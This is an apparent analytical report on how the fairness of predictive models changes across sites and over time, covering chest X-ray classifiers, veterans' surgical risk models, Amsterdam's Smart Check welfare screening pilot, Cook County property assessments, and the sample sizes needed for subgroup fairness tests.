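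The researchers then compared each model's fairness gap in Boston with its gap at the outside sites, for each of 16 combinations of task and patient grouping. In five of the 16, the correlation was negative, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but weak (below 0.5). In the remaining eight, the gap in Boston was a reasonable guide to the gap elsewhere, and the correlation reached 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age. Overall performance carried over well in all 16. A developer could therefore have trusted the Boston ranking of models by accuracy, but the ranking by fairness would have been useful in only about half of the combinations.

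Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race, so the results by race depend on a single outside site. Those results include the negative correlation that the researchers highlight as an example, −0.50 for a collapsed lung by race and sex together.

The researchers trained one model at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality. It passed a fairness test there but failed in Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women than for men. The error rate there was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men.

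The researchers set a separate threshold for each dataset to balance missed cases against wrong flags. If they did this for the outside datasets too, part of the rise could come from the new thresholds rather than the new patients. Healthy X-rays are four times as common in the Boston data as in the Stanford data, which would favour a threshold that calls more people healthy.

They also checked whether unequal disease rates explained the gaps by rebalancing the test images so that every combination of age and race had the same number of images and the same disease prevalence. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained. This suggests that composition was only part of the cause, although the study did not fully isolate its effect.

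### Choosing a model for a hospital not yet seen

A developer usually has to pick a model before seeing data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules that use only Boston data to choose among models with close to the best overall performance. For each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and patient grouping, they compared the model each rule chose with the one that was fairest at the outside site.

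Two selection rules did better on average than picking the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Both picked the model whose internal representation revealed the least about patients' groups. In the best training method, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the representation, while the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

For two of these three comparisons, the study reports p-values below 10⁻⁹³, which exaggerate the certainty. A rank test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The researchers probably compared 1,000 random resamples of the results, in which case the p-value depends largely on how many resamples they drew. The ranking of the rules is useful evidence, but the p-values do not measure how much fairness would improve if a hospital followed it.

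Removing group information also has limits. Sex is a cause of some diseases, such as breast cancer, and a model that ignored it would be worse for everyone. The study measured missed illness, whereas Parikh and colleagues looked at demographic parity and found that a model trained to hide group membership still developed a large gap when base rates changed.

Other methods have reduced gaps at outside sites, so Yang and colleagues' result does not mean that local repairs always fail elsewhere. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on about 200,000 Stanford X-rays and added its synthetic images to a diagnostic model's training data. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient with the disease than to one without it. On the NIH X-rays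 from Bethesda, the difference in AUC between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports lower bias by sex, age and race, both at the training site and outside it, after replacing a model's final stage and selecting extra cases for training, but it used only the Stanford and Boston datasets. Results also depend on the type of model. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) found that methods that adapt a large model through its image input alone had unstable fairness on new datasets.

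Some models are biased against the same groups at every site where they are tested. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, it matched or beat radiologists in overall accuracy, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did. It missed more disease in women, younger patients and Black patients. The pattern persisted on datasets from other places, so an ordinary fairness test at the first hospital would have caught it. In the Spanish data, the gap between the sexes exceeded five points for 31 of 48 findings.

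### Ten years of surgery at veterans' hospitals

A model's fairness can change over time even at a single hospital, which sees new patients every year. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call such changes fairness drift. They say it can happen when the data shift differently for different groups, or when an update to the model helps one group more than another.

Researchers studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on the 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured each model's performance by sex and race in every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They kept one version of each model unchanged and updated another whenever its predicted risks stopped matching the overall outcomes.

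Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period. That rise alone cannot have changed the gaps between women and men in the unchanged models, because changing only the groups' sizes leaves each group's error rates the same. Something else must have changed among the women, the men or both, such as their ages, their operations or how hospitals recorded outcomes. The study does not separate these possible causes. Readmissions also fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations over the same years, and the pandemic disrupted all three outcomes in 2020.

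The gaps between women and men in the 2013 test data were already large, and some were very uncertain. The table shows the study's figures converted into true and false positive rates. A negative number means the rate was lower for women.

| Predicted outcome | True positive rate, women minus men | 95% interval | False positive rate, women minus men | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
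| Death | +8.6 points | −22.5 to +21.5 | −12.5 points | −13.8 to −11.2 |
| Readmission | −13.8 points | −22.2 to −7.3 | −11.4 points | −13.1 to −9.7 |
| Pneumonia | −17.9 points | −34.4 to −1.4 | −9.3 points | −10.5 to −8.1 |

The data are compatible with the model catching anywhere from 22 percentage points fewer to 21 points more of the women who died. The test set had only about 2,600 operations on women, and probably fewer than 30 of those patients died. The estimates of false positive rates are much more precise because nearly everyone survived.

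These models flagged women less often than men from the start, as one would expect from a single threshold when women have fewer complications. The study shows that several gaps between women and men changed, not that models that started out fair later failed.

| Gap | Unchanged model | Updated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and false positives by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
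| Accuracy and false positives by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy and false positives by sex, pneumonia | Widened | No clear difference from the unchanged model |
| Accuracy and false positives by race, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Match between predicted and actual risk by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the unchanged model in later years |

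Women had lower false positive rates at the start, so the wider gap between the sexes presumably means that false positives became even more concentrated among men. For outcomes this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on false positives, so it adds little information. A model could miss many more of the women who develop pneumonia, and its accuracy for women would barely change.

In the last row of the table, the gap between men and women narrowed because the unchanged pneumonia model's predicted risks became less accurate for men, while staying about as accurate for women. Updating the model corrected the predictions more for men than for women, and a gap remained. Davis and colleagues link this to the number of men in the data. Each update applied the same correction to everyone's predicted risk, and men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so the correction mostly suited men.

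The number of updates did not predict the result either. The readmission model needed six and the pneumonia model four, yet only the readmission model's gap in false positives by sex returned to near its original size. The researchers call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold (0.01) than usual. The general finding that routine updating can narrow a gap, widen it or leave it unchanged is better supported than any single row of the table.

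### How often gaps appear elsewhere

Gaps in accuracy between groups of patients can be large when a model is moved to another hospital, even in the same country. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models at ten US hospitals to predict death in intensive care and tested each model at the other hospitals. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The share of deaths the model missed typically differed between the two groups by about nine percentage points, and the middle half of the differences ran from 4.6 to 16.8. Some models were worse for the minority patients and some for the majority. The usual measures of overall performance did not show which hospitals had large gaps.

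Chance accounts for some of this. Each test used 1,631 patients, few of whom died, and one hospital had only 74 minority patients. When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 patients per test, the typical gap fell to four points. Pooling also mixes patients from different hospitals, so the drop could reflect smaller differences between the groups being compared as well as less chance variation.

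Newer studies have found smaller gaps, or none. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) tested a Stanford model on 397,150 veterans. The model predicts which surgical patients will still be using opioids months later, an outcome more than twice as common among the veterans as at Stanford (34.3% against 14.7%). At Stanford, the model's AUC was statistically equal across the groups they compared. Among the veterans, it was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for others, a small difference that the Stanford test, with 8,301 patients, could easily have missed. The difference by previous opioid use was larger, with an AUC of 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before and 0.68 for those who had not. Retraining on the veterans' records raised the overall AUC from 0.70 to 0.82 but did not remove that difference.

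*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a model for patients in seven hospitals around Toronto that performed differently by age but consistently across the sexes. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, a model's true positive rate for one outcome was 96% at one centre and 63% at another, yet external testing found equal performance by race and sex. A model can therefore perform worse at one site than another without becoming unfair to the groups tested. But if one centre treats mostly poorer patients, the difference between centres is a fairness problem that a comparison by race and sex may not show.

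Nobody can yet say how common such failures are, because few developers look for them. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested the model at an outside centre, and 11 checked fairness across groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found accuracy gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 had set a fairness threshold in advance, so none of the models strictly passed or failed.

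Breast screening has been studied for longer, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found no study that had planned a comparison by ethnicity. The review also describes how easily a threshold goes out of date. At one British programme, the manufacturer's threshold would have called back 48.3% of women for further tests. Local adjustment cut the rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the X-ray machines then roughly tripled it, with no change in the women who came for screening.

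## Two public systems observed in use

The medical studies ran models on old records, so no prediction affected a patient's care. Two local governments have used models for real decisions, and both released enough data for outsiders to check how fairness changed. Amsterdam used a model in 2023 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, uses one to estimate home values for property tax.

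### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, which can delay payments. In 2019 the city began to design a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

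The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records with the journalists. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that they instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The results therefore depend on the city's honesty, although Lighthouse saw no sign of altered numbers. They also depend on the city's record-keeping, and it could not recreate its original split between training and test data.

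Smart Check gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The city removed age after objections from a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a longer account by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

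The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been worth investigating. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

Such data include only people about whom a caseworker had already found something suspicious. Even those labelled as not worth investigating looked suspicious before they were cleared, so they may have little in common with an ordinary applicant. This is a version of the problem that Kallus and Zhou studied, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes are in the data.

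### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalise the false positive share across groups, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a harm, and that no group should bear more of it than another. It also considered comparing the share of flags that were wrong, but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

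The false positive share is also more practical to compute, because the city only has to know which of the people it flagged had made errors. Everyone else just counts towards the total. To compute a false positive rate, the city would also have to know which unflagged applicants had made errors, and it did not investigate most of them.

Lighthouse published these results for the first version of the model:

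| | Dutch citizens | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate (derived) | 44% | 59% |

On most of these measures, people without Dutch citizenship fared worse under the model. But flags on Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrong, so a city that had chosen to measure fairness by the share of wrong flags would have tried to correct the model in favor of Dutch citizens.

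The last two rows are calculated from the others. Wrongly flagged people were 13.70% of all Dutch citizens in the data and 25.86% of the Dutch citizens who were not worth investigating. People not worth investigating therefore made up 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, of the Dutch citizens, so the base rate, the share worth investigating, was 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for everyone else in the data.

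Lighthouse identifies the table's figures only as results of the original model, without specifying which people they describe. The base rates of 47% and 60% suggest the training data, where more than half of the cases were positive. They are much too high for ordinary applicants, although the non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch one, which matches the 30% difference that Lighthouse reports for a trial on recent applications.

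The percentages for non-citizens also fit a small sample. The smallest group that reproduces all four has 345 people, 61 of them wrongly flagged. A group of that size could easily come from test data held back from 3,400 investigations, whereas nearly a year of applications should include far more non-citizens. The table therefore probably describes past investigations, although the match with the recent-applications trial leaves some doubt. If the group did number 345, its false positive share has a margin of error of about four percentage points, as large as the gap between the groups.

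### Reweighting and the test it passed

Before using the model on anyone, the city tried it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, in what it called the pre-pilot. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

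The city examined caseworkers' decisions under the old process and found a different bias. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city then tried to correct only the model's nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training.

1. It sorted the training cases by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by label (worth investigating or not).
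2. It gave more weight to Western cases that were worth investigating and to non-Western cases that were not.
3. It gave less weight to the other two kinds of case.
4. It retrained the model on the weighted data and compared the false positive shares again.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western people, and 470 of the Western people and 600 of the non-Western people were worth investigating. To give both groups the same weighted base rate of 53.5%, each Western case worth investigating counts as 1.14 cases and each non-Western case worth investigating counts as 0.89. Each remaining Western case counts as 0.88 and each remaining non-Western case as 1.16.

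Nationality is not an input to the model, but the weights still affect the model's scores. If non-Western applicants have more registered addresses on average, the difference between the groups accounts for part of the link between having many addresses and investigation-worthiness in the unweighted data. The weights weaken that link, so the retrained model adds less to the score of an applicant with many addresses.

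After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the project could continue because the model was fair. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) also describes a model that passed its test phase after some adjustment. The city reported in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

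That comparison with caseworkers did not show that every gap was small. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before reweighting, and the difference grew afterwards. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials about the same weakness before the pilot. He wrote that the corrected model might be fair on average to people with a migration background and still be unfair to women in that group. The city's method did not rule this out. The city chose a measure and compared groups in its dataset, as openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* describes, so the result covered only the groups the city named and the people in that dataset.

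### The 2023 pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on live applications. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. For most of the groups Lighthouse compared, the bias was in the opposite direction to the first model's bias in the pre-pilot.

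Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations, and that its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports from the final evaluation that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. More investigations with the same success rate would mean more people wrongly flagged, so either the two accounts are based on different ways of counting or one of them is wrong.

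Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Whether the reversal could be chance

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Whether chance could explain a 22% difference depends on how many of these people the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's article gives only the ratio, though Lighthouse released the counts by group as data files. The total is enough to estimate how many wrong flags would make chance an unlikely explanation. The table assumes 800 men and 800 women, the split that gives the most precise comparison.

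| Applicants wrongly flagged | Men | Women | Women's risk compared with men's (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 36 | 44 | 20% lower to 88% higher |
| 10% | 72 | 88 | 9% lower to 64% higher |
| 20% | 144 | 176 | Equal to 49% higher |

The difference between women and men is therefore statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in five. Caseworkers had flagged about 7% of beneficiaries, and around half of investigations found nothing wrong, so they wrongly flagged perhaps 4%. An increase to about five times that share would be very large, but it is possible because the first model had high false positive rates on its test data.

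The swing from 14% more wrong flags for men in the pre-pilot to 22% more for women in the pilot compares two uncertain measurements. If the pre-pilot and pilot had each produced 80 wrong flags, chance alone would produce a swing at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With 160 in each, it would do so about one time in eight, and with 320, about one time in fifty.

The evidence for a reversal by nationality may be stronger. Lighthouse describes the false positive share in the pilot as substantially higher for Dutch applicants than for immigrants, and a larger difference can be distinguished from chance with fewer cases. The number of groups showing a reversal adds less evidence than it seems to, because the groups overlap. For example, most Dutch citizens also count as Western, so those two comparisons largely repeat each other.

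The city's verdict of "inconclusive" on the difference between women and men seems right unless the model wrongly flagged a very large share of applicants. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to roughly 7,000 applications. If 10% of applicants were wrongly flagged, the city would have needed about that many for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

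### Possible causes

Lighthouse attributes the excess of investigations to the threshold. Suppose half the cases in the training data were positive and the scores matched the true chances there, but only 7% of real applicants were worth investigating. By Bayes' rule, an applicant who scored 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The real mismatch was probably smaller, since the model's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'. A low threshold explains why the model flagged too many people, but does not by itself explain why the extra errors fell on women and Dutch nationals.

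The lower base rate in the applicant population cannot explain the reversal by nationality either. The false positive share equals (1 − base rate) × false positive rate, so it rises when the base rate falls and the false positive rate stays the same. If the first model had kept its false positive rates and both groups' base rates had fallen to 5%, it would have wrongly flagged 24.6% of Dutch citizens and 41.7% of non-citizens. The four-point gap against non-citizens would have grown to 17 points.

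The same happens to a corrected model. Suppose reweighting had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups, at base rates of 47% for Dutch citizens and 60% for non-citizens. The false positive rates would then be 28.3% and 37.5%. If those rates stay fixed while both base rates fall to 5%, the shares become 26.9% and 35.6%, again worse for non-citizens. Base rates alone could reverse the gap only if more than 28% of non-citizens were worth investigating when 5% of Dutch citizens were. If the reversal was real, then almost certainly either the false positive rates changed or staff changed how they decided which flags were wrong.

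Staff judgement is a plausible cause. In the pilot, a false positive was a flagged application that city employees decided was not worth investigating. If they found fault more readily with applications from non-Dutch people, some of the model's wrong flags in that group would have been recorded as correct. The same tendency could explain why the caseworkers' own decisions had seemed to favour non-Dutch people. However, the experts in the pre-pilot also worked for the city, and their checks suggested the opposite. Independent reviewers could test this explanation by judging the pilot cases again without seeing the applicants' nationality.

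The reweighting may also have overcorrected. If part of the first model's measured bias against migrants was due to chance, removing the whole gap in that sample would overshoot in the next one. The repair to the Boston intensive-care model in the last section backfired in a similar way. Overcorrection explains the reversal by nationality better than the reversal by gender, because the city had not tried to correct for gender bias.

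Finally, the applicants may have changed. The last pre-pilot applications were made more than a year before the pilot, and the earlier ones were made during the pandemic. A change in the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would not have affected the gap between the two groups, but a change within one of the groups could have. For example, if Dutch applicants in 2023 were more often parents, and the model wrongly flagged parents more often, the Dutch false positive share would have risen.

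A demographic cause is possible but unproven. The city gave Lighthouse separate results for each of eight characteristics, including gender, citizenship and parenthood. These results can show whether the share of parents rose among all applicants, but not whether it rose among Dutch applicants. Testing the explanation would require the share of applicants with each combination of characteristics, and the false positive rate for each combination, in both periods.

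### Property assessment in Cook County

Cook County's property assessments offer a better chance of separating a model's effect from the effect of its surroundings. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied how the county estimates the value of homes. An owner's property tax bill is proportional to this estimate, called the assessed value. Liu considers the tax fair if homes with the same market value get the same assessed value, and if cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same fraction of their price.

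The county used to assess cheap homes at a higher fraction of their value than expensive ones. It fitted a separate linear regression in each township, and staff then changed individual results by hand without documenting why. Using a single set of coefficients for a whole township pulls estimates towards the middle, so it overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

A new assessor took office in 2018 and replaced the previous method with a machine-learning system. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and uses much more detailed location data. The county reassesses one third of its territory each year and keeps those values until the area's next turn. The new system therefore reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022, and the southern and western suburbs, which Liu calls the South, in 2023.

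Liu measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changed with sale price, expressed as a slope on logarithmic scales. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same share of their sale price, and a negative slope means that cheap homes are over-assessed relative to expensive ones. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43 when comparing homes in the same township and in neighbourhoods with the same share of Black and Hispanic residents. At that slope, if the county assessed a $200,000 home at its full price, it would assess a $400,000 home at about $297,000.

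### How the comparison works

A before-and-after comparison in Chicago could mix the effects of the new system with those of the pandemic housing market, which affected prices everywhere. Liu therefore used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the slope in areas that did not yet have the system from the change in Chicago. If Chicago's slope had risen by 0.25 and the slope elsewhere by 0.03, the estimated effect would be 0.22.

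The analysis covers 176,567 sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2022. It allows the average assessment ratio to differ in every township and quarter, so a 10% cut to all values in a township would not affect the result. This matters because the county reduced assessed values in 2020 to account for the pandemic. The reductions averaged around a tenth and varied by neighbourhood.

The method assumes that, without the new system, Chicago's slope would have changed in parallel with the slopes elsewhere. No test can prove this, but Liu could check whether the slopes had moved together before the reform. In the quarters just before it, the differences were close to zero.

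### The effect in Chicago

The reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216 on average over two years, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. In the example above, the $400,000 home would now be assessed at about $345,000 instead of $297,000. The average error in assessed values, as a percentage of the sale price, fell from 40% to 28%.

Liu also converts the estimate into tax. The assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19%, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. At Chicago's tax rate, that is worth about $660 a year. This figure assumes that the whole adjustment came from lowering the cheaper home's assessed value. If the county also raised the assessed values of expensive homes, the owner of the cheaper home saved less.

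The statistical uncertainty is hard to judge because the county introduced the system area by area, and there are only three areas. The thousands of sales in Chicago therefore count as only one area that changed. Liu's preferred method accounts for this by simulating errors that affect whole areas, and it gives a p-value of 0.03 for the estimate of 0.216. Without the adjustment for neighbourhood racial composition, the estimate is 0.186 and the p-value is 0.08. Treating the 38 townships as separate pieces of evidence gives p-values below 0.01, but overstates how much independent information there is.

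Liu also checked how often the treated area would show the largest effect if the reform had been assigned at random to one of the three areas. The answer is one time in three, which is the lowest figure this check can produce with only three areas. The timing of the change is more persuasive than any of these p-values. The slope changed in the first quarter under the new values and stayed changed for all eight quarters in the study.

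The estimate also reflects the combined effect of several changes, because the county replaced the model, the data, the review procedures and the rules for adjusting results at the same time. In 2021 only, it also corrected the model's estimates within bands of predicted value, which directly affects the slope Liu measures. Liu cannot separate the effect of this step from the rest using the county's published data, so Liu uses Chicago's 2024 reassessment, which omitted the step, as an indirect check. It is safer to credit the reform as a whole than the machine-learning model alone.

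The result by race is less certain. Among homes with the same price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessment ratios before the reform. Liu attributes this to the old system's use of coarse neighbourhood averages, which pulled down the estimates for relatively expensive homes in cheap areas. This relationship weakened after the reform, but the p-value for the change is 0.12, and similar changes occurred with other reassessments, including one that used the older workflow.

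### The same system in the suburbs

The new system had no detectable effect on the slope in either suburban area.

| Area and year | Slope before the reform | Effect on the slope | Average error before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.216 | 40.0% and 28.0% |
| North, 2022 | About half as steep as Chicago's | No meaningful change | 17.1% and 15.9% |
| South, 2023 | −0.46 in 2017, then flatter | −0.01 (standard error 0.03) | 26.7% and about the same |

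Taken at face value, the standard error of the estimate for the South puts the effect between about −0.07 and +0.05, which rules out an improvement close to Chicago's.

There was less to correct in the North because assessments there were already much more accurate. That does not explain the South, where the slope in 2017 was slightly steeper than Chicago's in 2020. Liu attributes the South's result to house prices changing while assessed values stayed the same. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the South's neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

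Suppose the county assesses a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. The cheaper home is assessed at 120% of its price and the other at 90%, so the cheaper home is over-assessed by a third relative to the expensive one. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 20% and the expensive one's by 5%, the ratios fall to 100% and 86%. The relative over-assessment halves to about 17%, although the county has not changed either assessment.

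In the South, the slope similarly flattened from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 values were still in force. This fairness drift reduced the unfairness. A reassessment in 2020, under an interim version of the system, flattened the slope by only another 0.02.

This still left a slope of about −0.36, close to Chicago's starting value. Unless the slope kept flattening considerably over the next two years, the earlier price rises can explain only part of the missing effect. Liu attributes the rest to prices stalling in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest. The new system had valued homes there at roughly the level prices had reached, which was more than buyers then paid. In Chicago, prices in the fastest-rising neighbourhoods kept going up, so the same system under-assessed those homes.

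The evidence for this second part is weaker. Liu measured the tilt in the new values directly, but the explanation for why the 2023 reassessment made them no more accurate is based on reconstructed models, not on a comparison with an otherwise identical area where prices kept rising. The South also differed from Chicago in other ways. Its interim reassessment in 2020 had already cut the average error to 26.7%, slightly below the level Chicago reached with the full system, and its values did not get the extra correction that Chicago's received in 2021.

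The price of a home with given features changed, which makes this a concept shift. The explanation does not require a demographic shift, such as cheap homes becoming a larger share of the housing stock or one group of owners replacing another. Some change in composition may have contributed, since Liu could measure the ratio only for homes that sold, and different homes sell each year.

### Comparing the two designs

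Cook County's assessed values stay the same between reassessments, so a change in the slope during that time must come from prices or the mix of homes sold, not from the model. In Amsterdam, the applicants, the economy and how staff judged applications could all have changed between the pre-pilot and the pilot, and the city had also retrained the model between the first test and live use.

The two also differ in how they establish the truth. Liu's measure uses sale prices, which come from buyers and sellers rather than the assessor's office, but it leaves out homes that did not sell. Amsterdam relied on city employees to decide whether an application had been worth investigating, so a change in those employees' standards would look the same as a change in the model's errors.

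Liu's comparison between areas supports a causal claim about Chicago if Chicago's slope would otherwise have moved in parallel with those of the other areas. It supports only a weaker claim about why the suburbs differed, because just three areas received the system and they differed in more than their housing markets. A later section covers the lesson Liu draws from this about when to audit.

Amsterdam's before-and-after comparison can show that a gap changed, if there are enough cases, but not why. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside the model at the start of the pilot, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left the city nothing to compare it with. The city could have randomly assigned incoming applications to the model or to caseworkers, then had reviewers judge all the flagged cases without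 knowing which method had flagged them. If both methods had wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals, the cause would probably have been something about that summer's applicants or the reviewers. If only the model had, the city would have had reason to look for a fault in it.

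## What testing during design can and cannot detect

Amsterdam's pilot was too small to show whether its model treated women worse than men. Tests that developers run before launch have the same weakness, especially for small groups. Testers also have to choose which subgroups to check, often without knowing who belongs to which group or what would have happened to the people an organisation turned away.

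### Too few people

In the earlier age example, the model wrongly flagged 26% of group A's repayers and 20% of group B's once A's applicants had become older. Suppose a lender wants to be able to detect a gap of that size. It tests at the 5% level, so it will report a gap one time in twenty when none exists. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of repayers it needs in each group:

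(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.26 − 0.20)² ≈ 770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap to three points raises the number to about 2,900.

If the lender compares women over 60 with men over 60, and each subgroup makes up 5% of repayers, it needs about 15,000 repayers in its test data to detect the six-point gap reliably. Comparing one such subgroup with everyone else takes 8,000 to 9,000, because the lender can measure the rate for everyone else precisely. With only 100 repayers in each subgroup, the test would miss the gap about five times in six.

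Rates of missed defaulters are harder to compare across subgroups because there are fewer defaulters to count. Telling a true positive rate of 69% from one of 75% takes about 880 defaulters per subgroup. If 10% of applicants default and each subgroup is 5% of applicants, the lender needs records on about 175,000 people. The surgical data included so few women who died that the interval for them was very wide.

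A fairness test cannot find a statistically significant gap in a subgroup below a certain size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this a resolution limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. When a model rejects 90% of the population, their test finds a disadvantage only if the subgroup has at least 35 members and all of them are rejected. This is because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected 2.5% of the time, which is the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the test certified a planted gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five members and 95% when it had 120.

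A rule that counts only proven gaps as violations therefore favours developers who test on few people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports that fairness measures built on hypothesis tests can instead encourage developers to gather more data. One option is to make the developer show that the gap is within the tolerance. If two groups of 770 repayers each have a measured rate of 20%, the gap between them has a margin of error of four points either way, so the lender could rule out a five-point gap but not a two-point one. Ruling out a two-point gap would take about 3,100 repayers in each group, even if the measured gap were zero.

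### Too many subgroups

Suppose the lender records ten yes/no attributes, such as whether an applicant is a parent or self-employed. For each attribute, a subgroup's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. Excluding the one that ignores every attribute, and so describes the whole population, leaves 59,048 subgroups. If the lender tested each at the 5% level, a fair model could fail about 2,950 of the tests by chance.

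The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The table shows how this changes the sample size needed to detect a difference between 26% and 20% with 80% power.

| Comparisons | Repayers needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 770 |
| 10 | 1,310 |
| 1,024 (all ten attributes specified) | 2,360 |
| 59,048 | 3,270 |

Correcting for 59,048 comparisons requires only about four times as many people per group as making one comparison. The small size of the subgroups is a bigger problem. A subgroup defined by all ten attributes contains 0.1% of people on average, so finding 2,360 repayers in it would take test data on about 2.4 million.

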